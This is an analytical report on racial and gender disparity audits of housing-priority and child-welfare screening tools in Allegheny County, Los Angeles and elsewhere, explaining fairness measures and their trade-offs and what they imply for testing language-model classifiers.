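# Disparity audits of housing and child-welfare risk tools, and what they imply for testing language-model classifiers before use

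## The tools, the decisions and the measures of disparity

Since the 2010s, public agencies in the United States have used scores to help decide which homeless people to offer housing first and which reports of child neglect to investigate. Some scores come from a survey, others from statistical models that run on government records. A disparity audit is a study of whether such a tool treats groups differently, most often Black and white people, and whether anything justifies the difference. Researchers, journalists, advocates and the agencies themselves have carried out these audits, mostly on tools already in use.

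An agency could now give the same job to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots. The older audits are the obvious place to look for what the agency should test before using one. How much they help depends on what the score is used to decide and which measure of disparity the auditor chose. Some of the usual measures are mathematically incompatible with each other.

### How homeless people get ranked for housing

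Coordinated entry is the intake system for homeless services in an American city or county. One agency assesses everyone who asks for help and ranks them for available places, instead of each housing provider keeping its own list. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) makes this a condition of its funding. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System*, HUD regulations from 2012 require local agencies to use a standardised assessment that can identify the most severe cases.

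Much of the evidence on these tools comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe how the county allocates housing to homeless people. A homeless person contacts the county's intake office. Staff confirm the person's living situation, produce a score, and then check which programmes the person qualifies for, since some places go only to certain groups, such as veterans or people with a long history of homelessness. A coordinator puts the person on the matching waiting lists. Staff need an update from each person every 45 days and take anyone they cannot reach off the list, unless the person is in a shelter or a street outreach programme. When a housing provider has an opening, it asks the county for a referral and enrols whomever the county sends.

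Enrolment brings case management and help with finding a home, but it does not guarantee one, because some people turn offers down or are in hospital or jail when the offer comes. A high score, a place in a programme and a home are therefore separate outcomes, and an audit has to state which of them it counts. The selection rate is the share of a group that a tool ranks high enough to be acted on. The service rate is the share of the group that enrols in a housing programme, whatever their scores. The placement decision in housing is the offer of a place in a programme, which comes after scoring and before enrolment.

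The ranking matters because most people on the list get nothing. In 2019 about 800 places came free in Allegheny County through turnover, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Supply also depends on federal politics. HUD's funding criteria for 2026 reserved $1.3 billion of the roughly $4 billion it distributes each year for programmes that had never received federal money. Barnett's *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing* (2026) reports that the agency for the Seattle area had to cut its request for existing permanent housing by as much as 58 percent. A federal court struck the rule down in November 2026, but HUD can still appeal. When there are fewer places, the service rate falls for everybody even if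 the tool stays the same.

### How hotline staff decide which reports to investigate

Child-welfare hotlines take calls from relatives, neighbours and people legally required to report suspicions, such as teachers and doctors. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County handles these reports, which are called referrals. State staff first sort them into two classes. The county must investigate any referral that alleges abuse as state law defines it. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, the county's call screeners recommend whether to "screen in" the referral, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. A supervisor reviews each recommendation.

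Neglect referrals made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). In the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, screeners sent 44 percent of neglect referrals to investigation between 2010 and September 2019.

An investigator then visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows 60 days for this. The agency can then close the matter or open a case, which may mean monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services, or, often as a last resort, a court order to remove the child. Removal followed within three months in about 9 percent of the neglect referrals that screeners sent on. Screening is therefore separate from the placement decisions in child welfare, which are the removal of a child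 from home and the choice of a foster home. Other staff make those decisions later.

### The scores

The oldest of the tools is the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, a survey that two consulting groups released in 2013. A case manager asks the questions aloud. In the Los Angeles version, which The Markup analyzed item by item, the answers determine 16 components, each scored zero or one, and people aged 17 or younger, or 60 or older, get an extra point. A person who has been attacked since becoming homeless, or has threatened or attempted self-harm in the past year, gets the point for "risk of harm". The total runs from 0 to 17, and a higher total generally means higher priority for permanent housing. The total depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger about drugs, violence and mental illness. It is not a probability of any particular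 event, so an auditor who wants to count the survey's errors must first choose an outcome to compare it with.

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the survey with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a statistical model that uses the county's existing records of jail bookings, court cases, medical claims, shelter stays and child-welfare history. The original version had three component models, which separately predicted a jail stay, a psychiatric hospital stay, and four or more emergency-room visits in the 12 months after assessment. An update in August 2025 added a fourth component for further homelessness. Each component gives a score from 1 to 20. The county converts these scores into points, with half the weight on homelessness, and converts the sum into a final score from 1 to 10. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) puts the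 effective cut-offs at 10 for single adults and 7 for families. Staff still make each referral, though Cheng and colleagues note that strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up or down the list. People whose records are too thin, about 5 percent by the county's estimate, can be assessed with a shorter survey scored on the same scale.

It is unclear whether the model uses race. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' FAQ document of January 2026 lists age and gender among the inputs "but not race". The department's methodology report from the same month includes race and ethnicity in the 30 demographic features considered, and reports that the homelessness component kept 29 of them. One of the two documents is wrong or loosely worded, and an outside auditor would want to know which before running any tests.

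The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. It dates from August 2016 and was, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the first automated model of its kind in child protection. For each child in the household, it estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates, and converts that estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The model does not use race as a predictor. The screener sees only the highest score among the children, and investigators never see it. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes, the default is "investigate" if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the home, and "screen out" if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older. The county has changed these cut-offs over the years. Supervisors can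 override either default and regularly do.

A tool's label is the recorded outcome that it predicts or that an auditor checks it against. The AFST's label is court-ordered removal, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". These outcomes differ because removal is a court's decision, and a child can come to harm without being removed.

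Many of the people who study these tools also built them. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team behind both county models and co-wrote the Cheng and Rittenhouse papers, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein worked on the AFST. This overlap is a reason to want outside replications, though it does not make their numbers wrong.

An LLM classifier in any of these jobs would read a record or a set of case notes and assign a category or a score. A housing agency might give it the intake interview and ask for a priority level, and a hotline might give it the screener's call notes and ask for "investigate" or "screen out". Either could rely on written instructions alone or first train the model on past cases. Free text would be a new input, since the existing tools use ticked boxes and database fields. The output would still be a flag or a score, and auditors could count the classifier's mistakes as they would for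 the existing tools.

### Four measures of disparity

Suppose a tool either flags a person or does not, and the auditor later learns who had the outcome. Each person then belongs in one of four cells: true positives (TP, flagged and had the outcome), false positives (FP, flagged and did not), false negatives (FN, not flagged but had it) and true negatives (TN, neither). With $N$ people in the group,

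$$\text{selection rate}=\frac{TP+FP}{N}$$

$$\text{false negative rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

People often get the denominators of the error rates wrong. The false negative rate is the share of people who had the outcome, such as going to jail or hospital, whom the tool had rated low. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not have the outcome whom the tool had flagged. Neither is a share of the people the tool flagged.

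Calibration by group starts from the score instead. A tool is calibrated by group if the same score goes with the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Writing $S$ for the score, $Y=1$ for the outcome, and $a$ and $b$ for two groups,

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{group }a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{group }b)\quad\text{for every score } s$$

A tool that only flags or does not flag has just two "scores" to check. The auditor can check precision, which is the share of flags that turn out right, $TP/(TP+FP)$, and the outcome rate among people without a flag. Similarly, if an LLM classifier returns only a category, the auditor can compare outcome rates only by category.

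All of this sounds like a list of things a fair tool should satisfy at once. It can't, in general.

### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people. The outcome occurs for 30 percent of Group A and 15 percent of Group B. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who have the outcome, and 60 percent of the people it flags have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
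|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, had the outcome | 180 | 90 |
| Flagged, did not have it | 120 | 60 |
| Not flagged, had the outcome | 120 | 60 |
| Not flagged, did not have it | 580 | 790 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 17.1% (120 of 700) | 7.1% (60 of 850) |

Among people who will never have the outcome, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. Nobody designed the tool to produce this gap. It arises because Group A has more true cases, so a tool that catches the same share of true cases in both groups raises more correct flags in Group A. If its precision is also the same in both groups, it raises more wrong flags in Group A too, and these fall on a smaller pool of people without the outcome.

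One could try to close the gap by flagging more people in Group B. Raising that group's false positive rate to 17.1 percent would mean wrongly flagging about 146 people instead of 60. If the tool still caught 90 true cases, only 38 percent of its Group B flags would be correct, compared with 60 percent in Group A, and a caseworker would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the person's group. Keeping precision at 60 percent as well would require 219 correct flags, but Group B has only 150 true cases.

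The general relation is short. Write $p$ for the group's outcome rate, FNR and FPR for the two error rates, and PPV for precision. The tool flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ people correctly. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Multiply the two and divide by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

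If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different $p$, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right or the tool catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later co-wrote the Allegheny housing study, published this result in 2017 in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a paper on scores that predict reoffending.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a version for graded scores in 2016, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Relabel each score with the outcome frequency it stands for, so that a calibrated score of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the people who get it have the outcome. The average score in a group then has to equal the group's outcome rate. Let $y$ be the average score among people who had the outcome and $x$ the average among people who did not. Then

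$$p\,y+(1-p)\,x=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Equal treatment in terms of errors would mean the same $x$ and the same $y$ in both groups. When $p$ differs, the equation allows that only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. (The worked example breaks full calibration too, as it happens. Among people without a flag, 17.1 percent of Group A and 7.1 percent of Group B have the outcome.)

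A tool can therefore have equal precision and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the tool is perfect, and neither is true in Allegheny County. In the county's tests of the updated AHA, 58 percent of people with the top score of 10 used a shelter or had contact with street outreach workers within a year, and that group included only 16 percent of all the people who did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the one-year risk of homelessness at 38 percent for men and 26 percent for women. At those rates, the formula gives a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for men as for women.

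That kind of calculation seems more useful to an auditor than the bare statement that fairness measures conflict, because it gives the size of the gap that the outcome rates alone would produce. A ratio well away from 1.7 would mean that the tool also catches different shares of male and female cases, or that its flags are right at different rates for the two groups, and a developer can investigate either. The calculation assumes that the recorded outcome rates are accurate. Selective labels put that in doubt, because agencies record some outcomes only for people who received a certain decision, and the decision can change other outcomes.

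### Which error harms whom

The measures conflict, so someone has to choose between them, and the sensible basis is how each kind of error affects the person it happens to. Those effects differ between the two fields because a high score is welcome in housing but usually unwelcome in child welfare.

In housing, the more serious error is the false negative, where a person heading for jail or a hospital ward gets a low score and loses the chance of a home. A false positive is somebody who gets a place but would have avoided those events anyway. It is hard to say this harms the person housed, who was homeless, but it does harm whoever was next on the list.

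But scarce housing makes the false negative rate harder to interpret. If single adults need a score of 10, the tool selects roughly a tenth of them. About 32 percent of the people in the county's training data were homeless again within the year. In a group like that, even a perfect tool that could select only one person in ten would miss at least 68 percent of those who become homeless again. The level of the rate therefore mostly reflects how many homes there are, and an audit can attribute only the difference between groups to the tool.

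At the hotline, a false positive means an unnecessary investigation, in which a stranger enters the home, the child's teacher is questioned, and the family may wait up to two months. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out that a neglect investigation cannot put a parent on the state's child-abuse registry. It can still end with an open case. A false negative leaves a child in danger, which most people would consider worse than an unnecessary visit. The department's aims for the AFST mention both errors. By its account, both were common before the tool was introduced, when screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. An audit of a hotline tool therefore needs both error rates, and the false positive rate is the one that measures needless intrusion into families.

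The worked example looks even-handed as a housing score, because people with the outcome have the same 40 percent chance of being missed in either group. As a hotline score with the same counts, it leads to investigations of 17 percent of the Group A families who would never have had a child removed and 7 percent of such families in Group B. An agency that used the same pass mark for an LLM classifier in its housing and child-welfare offices would be checking the wrong error in one of them.

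## Comparing homelessness survey scores between groups

An auditor who doesn't know what later happened to people can't count either kind of error. But the scores are still on file, usually with each person's race and gender, and the best-known audits of homelessness surveys compare scores between those groups. An agency could do the same with an LLM classifier before launch by running it on last year's intake records. However, a lower average score for one group could mean either that the tool underrates the group or that the group needs less help.

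### The gap in four communities and in Los Angeles

C4 Innovations, a consultancy on homelessness services, gathered assessments from 2014 to 2018 in the areas around Portland, Seattle and Tacoma on the West Coast and Roanoke in Virginia. In *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019) pooled data on 18,793 single adults and 6,065 families from every area except Tacoma, whose county used its own variant of the VI-SPDAT. They compared average scores, then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a high score change with race when other traits stay the same.

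White adults averaged 9.16 points and people of colour 8.71. The difference is less than half a point on a 17-point scale, or about 0.12 standard deviations, and is statistically significant mainly because the sample is large. A score of 8 or more leads to a recommendation to assess the person for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support services and no time limit. Among White adults, 63.4 percent scored at least 8, compared with 57.9 percent of people of colour.

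The study's text wrongly describes this as people of colour being "32% less likely" to get a high score. The regression gave an odds ratio of 0.76. Its inverse, 1.32, means that White adults had 32 percent higher odds, which is different from a 32 percent higher probability. Going by the percentages, people of colour were about 9 percent less likely to reach a score of 8.

Pooling everyone who isn't White also hides large differences between groups. American Indian and Alaska Native adults averaged 10.83, well above White adults, while Black adults averaged 8.39, which was 0.77 points below White adults. The gap for the pooled group was only 0.45 points.

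Among families, 55.5 percent of White families and 53.0 percent of families of colour scored 8 or higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The family results are also less trustworthy. In the family regression, a point for mental health was associated with less than half the odds of a high score. An added point can't lower the total, so the answers and totals in that dataset probably don't match.

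The four communities took part as partners. The response that mattered came from OrgCode, one of the survey's two developers. It had earlier complained that communities used a quick first screen as if it were a full assessment. In 2020 it announced that it would phase out support for the survey, partly because of the questions raised about race.

The Markup's 2023 investigation used 158,509 Los Angeles assessments from January 2016 to October 2022, obtained through a public records request. It excluded families, because the data described only the head of the household, and analysed the remaining 139,931 assessments. It compared how often each group scored in the local agency's top band, which starts at 12 points for adults. Among adults, 32 percent of White people were in that band, compared with 28 percent of Latino people and 26 percent of Black people. The gaps shrank only slightly in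 regressions that adjusted for year, area, age, gender and veteran status.

The gap was much wider among young people, who take a different version of the survey. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* reports that 67 percent of White young people reached the top band in 2021, compared with 56 percent of Latino and 46 percent of Black young people.

Both audits also compared the groups on each component of the score. In Los Angeles, Black adults got the point less often than White adults on every component. The widest gap was in substance use, where 24 percent of Black adults and 35 percent of White adults got the point. In Wilkey and colleagues' data on single adults, substance use also showed the largest disparity, and race predicted the answer on 11 of 16 components. White adults scored more often on eight of these, including mental health, medications and emergency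 visits. People of colour scored more often on three: sleeping outside a shelter, lacking meaningful daily activities and being unable to look after basic needs.

### From a score to an offer

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) did not dispute the numbers. It told The Markup that it knew of "troubling racial disparities" in its assessments, but said researchers had found that these effects "were not actually reflected in housing placements".

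The researchers, a team led from the University of Southern California, reviewed the survey from 2020 to 2023. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR) gives some support to LAHSA's reply. Black people received 51 percent of supportive-housing places between January 2016 and October 2018, and made up about 48 percent of the people in the team's test data. Their selection rate was lower than White people's, but their service rate was not low.

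Yet scores clearly matter for offers. Among adults with 11 points, fewer than 9 percent had the status "matched to permanent housing, not yet housed" when The Markup got its data. Among those with 17 points it was more than 33 percent. (The file held only each person's current status, so earlier matches are missing.)

These findings are compatible because staff look at more than the score. Some buildings take only veterans or people with a certain illness. Case managers can ask for exceptions, and a few are "notorious" among their colleagues for giving every client a score of 17. In the year to June 2020, 14 percent of the people who entered supportive housing had no survey score at all. Some part of this process seems to have offset the gap in scores, but the CESTTRR team had no data on which part. If an agency let a classifier fill vacancies straight from the ranking, it could lose the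 offset without noticing.

The cut-off is another weak point in these comparisons. More than 60 percent of people in Los Angeles scored high enough for supportive housing under the old threshold, but only about 12 percent got it within two years. Two staff members who match people to vacancies told The Markup that they start with people who scored 17, 16 and 15. A gap between groups at 8 points, or even at 12, is therefore measured some way below the scores where staff make those decisions. For any ranking tool, an auditor should find out how far down the list staff usually get and compare the groups there.

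### Equal need, different answers

Psychometricians, who study how tests and surveys measure people, have a name for one way that a survey can go wrong. Differential item functioning means that people with the same need answer a question differently depending on their group. For some level of need $n$,

$$P(\text{yes}\mid \text{need}=n,\ \text{group }A)\neq P(\text{yes}\mid \text{need}=n,\ \text{group }B)$$

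Suppose people answer a survey question about whether drinking has ever made them lose their housing, and a careful clinical interview separately establishes which of them have a serious drinking problem. The table compares Group A with three hypothetical versions of Group B. Each group has 100 people.

| | Serious problem | Of these, say yes | No serious problem | Of these, say yes | Total yes |
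|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 52 |
| Group B, less need, equally open | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 38 |
| Group B, same need, less open | 60 | 36 (60%) | 40 | 2 (5%) | 38 |
| Group B, more need, less open | 70 | 49 (70%) | 30 | 3 (10%) | 52 |

An auditor who sees only the last column finds the same 14-point gap whether Group B drinks less or admits less of its drinking. In the bottom row, the groups have equal scores but unequal need, so the auditor might pass the survey even though it misses 30 percent of the problem drinkers in Group B and 20 percent of those in Group A. An auditor can't turn a score gap into an error rate without a separate measure of need, which neither Wilkey and colleagues nor The Markup had.

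How openly people answer may play a part. Dennis Culhane, who studies social policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. The same article describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman who scored too low for housing while living in a Skid Row shelter. She later retook the survey with a case manager she trusted more, revealed more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, she had a studio apartment. This is one case, and her health may have changed between surveys, but it shows that a score can depend heavily on who asks the questions.

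An LLM classifier that reads case notes would depend on the same conversations. If Black clients tell a case manager less about drinking, the notes will contain less about it. A test that changes only the name on the record would not detect this difference in what the notes contain.

Clinical interviews are expensive, so researchers who test for differential item functioning usually match people on their total survey score instead. This works when only one or two questions are biased. If most questions under-record need in Group B, that group's total scores are too low as well, and the test compares its members with people in Group A whose real need is smaller. The test will then identify the worst questions but miss the under-recording common to most of them.

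In the conference study *Chronically Inaccurate*, Rehn (2026) tested for differential item functioning in 57,767 records from Utah's homelessness database for 2014 to 2022. The records cover the VI-SPDAT, the longer assessment it derives from, and the family versions of both. Rehn found that people of colour scored lower than White people, men lower than women, older adults lower than younger adults, and veterans lower than non-veterans.

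### What the Los Angeles review changed

The CESTTRR team did have a separate measure of need. The team linked 71,747 assessments of single adults, from July 2015 to October 2018, to county records for the next two years. It counted a person as vulnerable if they visited an emergency room or stayed in a county hospital, needed a psychiatric crisis service, had a jail booking or probation, got a substance-use diagnosis, or died. People who had been homeless and staff who worked with them helped choose these events.

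The survey was barely better than guessing. When one person who had such an event was compared with one who did not, the person who had the event scored higher in 54 percent of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.54. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a perfect tool would give 100.

For disparity, the team used a "generalised" false negative rate, which needs no cut-off. With $p$ as the predicted probability and $Y=1$ for people who had an event,

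$$\text{GFNR}=E[\,1-p\mid Y=1\,]$$

A high rate means that people who later had an event had low scores on average. The survey's rate was 54.1 percent for White people, 57.3 percent for Latino people and 60.0 percent for Black people. It was 60.8 percent for Black men and 58.3 percent for Black women.

These comparisons use the total score, so they don't identify individual questions that work differently by group. The team chose its questions using other criteria. It first used a statistical model to select 9 of the 35, because the rest added little to prediction. The community advisers thought 9 were too few, and the final version has 19. The model also assigned 14 points to a recent police detention of more than 24 hours, compared with 1 to 3 points for other questions. The team reduced the 14 points to 5.

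A version with new weights, tuned only for accuracy, reached an AUC of 0.64, but it still had a gap between Black and White people and created new gaps for White women and people aged 60 or over. So the team altered the training data. Among people in the advantaged group who had had an event, it relabelled those at lowest risk as not having had one. Among people in the disadvantaged group who had not had an event, it relabelled those at highest risk as having had one. It then retrained the model, tested it against the true outcomes, and repeated the process with different numbers of relabelled people until the racial gaps were below one percentage point. This reduced the AUC to 0.60.

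The gap between Black and White people shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 0.7 because the rate for White people rose to 60.6 percent, while the rate for Black people rose slightly, to 61.3 percent. On this measure, the new scoring didn't make vulnerable people in either group easier to identify. The rates depend on how the team converted points into probabilities, so the rise is less certain than the narrowing of the gap. A tool that gave everyone the same score would have no gap, so an auditor should never accept a small gap without an accuracy figure.

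The improvement also depends on the cut-off. The team recommended a priority flag at 17 points, a score that about 5 percent of past clients would have reached. They found that racial gaps in missed cases widen at lower cut-offs.

All the accuracy and disparity results come from rescoring answers to the old survey, not the one clients would now take. The advisers reworded most of the 19 questions, added assurances that a "yes" would not lead to punishment, and asked staff not to use the survey at a first meeting. In a pilot, 49 clients tried the new version and nearly all were comfortable with it, but the team did not keep their answers. It is not yet known whether the new wording narrows the gap in what people disclose.

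### Does a lower score mean less need?

If vulnerability means the events in the county's records, the Los Angeles numbers make it hard to believe that Black clients score lower on the VI-SPDAT because they are less vulnerable on average.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the shares that The Markup found in the top band imply that a randomly chosen White adult outscores a randomly chosen Black adult about 55 percent of the time. The survey's AUC is 54 percent, which means that someone heading for jail, hospital or death outscores someone who isn't about 54 percent of the time. So the survey separates White people from Black people about as well as it separates people who will have such an event from those who won't. Even if every White client went on to have one and no Black client did, a White client would outscore a Black client only about 54 percent of the time, provided nothing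 else linked scores to race. A realistic difference in events could therefore explain very little of the gap.

A defender of the score can answer that need means something else, such as the risk of staying homeless, but then the score should predict that risk. In a 2018 study that the CESTTRR team summarises, Molly Brown and colleagues followed 1,495 adults in one Midwestern community. People with higher scores returned to homeless services somewhat more often within two years, but the link was not statistically significant.

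The Utah study has the most direct evidence on returns to shelter. People without housing assistance returned after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for people with time-limited rent help and 1,522 days for those in permanent supportive housing. Rehn found that among people who got no housing, groups with low scores, particularly people of colour, had some of the highest return rates, which is the opposite of what the defender's explanation predicts.

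This evidence isn't conclusive. Rehn's conference abstract gives no return rates by group, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. Returning to a shelter is also an imperfect sign of need, because someone who sleeps in a car instead doesn't appear in the data, and groups may differ in how willing they are to use shelters. But the findings from both places agree, and there is little evidence that lower scores reflect lower need.

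### Newer tools

Many communities have replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Housing Prioritization Tool (HPT). *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework* (Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues, 2026) covers HPT scores in a Midwestern city from November 2022 to February 2024. White people averaged 25.85 and Black people 21.01. Men averaged 26.64 and women 22.04. Black women had the lowest scores, about 5.5 points below both Black men and White women and 9.5 points below White men. An audit by race alone would have found a gap of less than 5 points and would not have shown that Black women scored lowest.

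The race gap fell to 1.3 points when the model included other variables. The abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for this gap, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. The meaning of the drop depends on what the other variables are, because controlling for things the tool itself scores would remove part of the gap that the adjustment is meant to help explain.

Women had higher odds than men of a high VI-SPDAT score in the C4 data, and men scored lower in Utah. On the HPT, however, men scored much higher than women. The populations differ, but the choice of questions probably determines which gender appears to have greater need. Fackler and colleagues had no separate measure of need, so their data can't show which tool measures it more accurately.

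Race gaps can also favour Black applicants. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group of programmes gives money to people at risk of losing their homes. Applicants fill in an online risk screener. In *Serving Highest Needs*, a study for the California Policy Lab at the University of California, Klingmann and Gross (2026) examined about 55,000 applications from May 2021 to July 2025. The programmes prioritised 61 percent of them. Black applicants, young people and households with children were more likely than others to get priority.

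This screener favours a group that the VI-SPDAT ranks low, but that does not show that the screener is fair. Applicants get priority if their score passes a threshold or if they were homeless in the past two years, so the selection rate reflects both the score and a rule that bypasses it. Klingmann and Gross also point out that many people who look high-risk keep their homes without any help. Counting the screener's errors would require knowing which applicants would have become homeless without the money.

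These studies all compare groups under a single tool, but a trial in San Antonio compares two tools. The city's homelessness agency, SARAH, built a simpler replacement for the VI-SPDAT with racial equity as an explicit aim. LEO, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, describes the trial in *Homelessness Risk Assessment Tool*, which contains no results. A lottery decides which of the two assessments each eligible, consenting person gets, and LEO will then compare racial equity in services and time in stable housing between the two arms.

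The trial assigns the tools at random, so its two arms should be similar in need and in how openly people answer. If more Black people get homes in one arm, the tool is the likely reason. Comparing scores could not establish that. The trial still won't show whether the people who got homes were those who needed them most. Both arms also compete for the same homes, so the result will partly depend on how SARAH merges two different scales into one waiting list.

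## Checking child-welfare scores against outcomes and rebuilding the tools

Child-welfare databases usually record whether a court removed a child from home after a hotline call, so an auditor can run a model on old referrals and count its errors for each group. An auditor who also has the model can rebuild it with different inputs and see whether a racial gap shrinks. An agency could test an LLM classifier on past cases in much the same way, if it gives the tester enough data and access to the classifier.

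### The developers' test of the Allegheny tool

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) tested the AFST, which they had helped to build. They started with 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, before the tool existed, each covering one child on one referral. Because the model predicts removal after an investigation, they could use only the 46,503 records from referrals that screeners had sent on for investigation. They fitted models to 32,086 of these and tested them on the other 14,417.

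The team also admitted two mistakes in the original validation. The random split of records could put one child in the training data and a sibling, who often had the same outcome, in the test data. The model's 71 predictors were also chosen using all the data, including the test cases. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was, and the county was already using it when the team found them. Anyone who trains an LLM on case notes could repeat the first mistake, because the notes on one referral often cover several siblings.

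With a clean split between training and test data, a copy of the tool had an AUC of 0.74. At a cut-off of 16, which flags the riskiest quarter, it missed 46 percent of the children whom courts removed (the false negative rate) and flagged 20 percent of the other children (the false positive rate). Courts had removed about 13 percent of investigated children, so roughly 29 percent of flags would have been correct. A more flexible model raised the AUC to 0.80 and cut the false negative rate to 39 percent.

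The same score corresponded to different risks of removal for Black and White children. Courts removed 50 percent of Black children who scored 20, compared with 30 percent of White children with that score. A White child with a 20 faced about the same risk of removal as a Black child with an 18.

At the top of the scale, the tool overrated White children relative to actual removals, whereas critics usually accuse these tools of overrating Black families. The developers considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group. At the top of the scale, that would raise Black children's scores relative to White children's and could send more Black families to investigation. This would correct the scores only if courts and caseworkers remove Black and White children at the same level of danger, which can't be established from removal records.

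At the cut-off of 16, the false positive rate was much higher for mixed-race children than for White children, even though the tool ranked children about equally well within most racial groups. An auditor who compared only AUCs would have missed this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues note in a footnote that they found no strong sign of bias by sex or poverty.

These results cover only referrals that screeners chose to investigate, but the tool also scores those they screen out. In preliminary checks, the models also performed well on screened-out children who were soon reported again and then investigated. That is reassuring, but the checks leave out screened-out children who were not reported again.

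### One score for a whole household

The main outside audit is *The Devil is in the Details*, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published in 2023 after working with the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The county gave them de-identified records for 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables and the county's own division into training and test data. It also supplied the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors mostly studied the version in use in July 2021. They could score old referrals with that version, change one design choice, and score them again.

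The auditors first examined how the county turns a probability into a score. Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5 percent of the child records in the test data, so scores of 18 to 20 cover the 15 percent of records with the highest predicted risk. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received every score except 1 and 20.

But screeners see only the result for the highest-scoring child. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the household counts as high risk because of the 15-year-old's score, and the default is to investigate.

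More children also mean more chances of a high score. If each child independently had a 15 percent chance of scoring at least 18, then for a household with $n$ children

$$P(\text{at least one child scores 18 or more})=1-0.85^{\,n}$$

That is 15 percent for one child, 28 percent for two and 39 percent for three. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller.

Under the county's household rule, the tool would have labelled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors followed the county in counting a household as Black if anyone on the referral was recorded as Black, so households with more people on the referral were more likely to be counted as Black. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

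These are selection rates, so they don't show that the tool was wrong about Black households. The auditors also measured accuracy, and the tool often looked best when they did so one child at a time, as the developers had. When they measured it per household, as screeners use it, the AUC was sometimes lower, the false positive rate higher and the racial gaps in performance wider. An LLM classifier that reads a screener's notes would probably give one answer per referral, so an auditor should count its errors per referral.

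The auditors also used a measure called cross-AUC. An ordinary AUC for Black children compares Black children only with each other, but a hotline has to rank families of every race against one another. With $S$ as the score and $Y=1$ for removal, the cross-AUC for groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=P(S_a>S_b\mid Y_a=1,\;Y_b=0)$$

The ACLU team measured the chance that a removed child from one group ranks above a child from the other group who stayed at home. On this measure, it found markedly worse performance for Black people under every combination of scoring and outcome that it tried.

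### Records that never expire

Some of the tool's predictors are based on whether anyone in the household has ever had a record in a government database. A parent who spent one night in the county jail 15 years ago, without a conviction, still counts as having a record, and nothing the family does later can change that. These records are also much more common among Black households.

| Household has ever had a record of | Black households | Other households |
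|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

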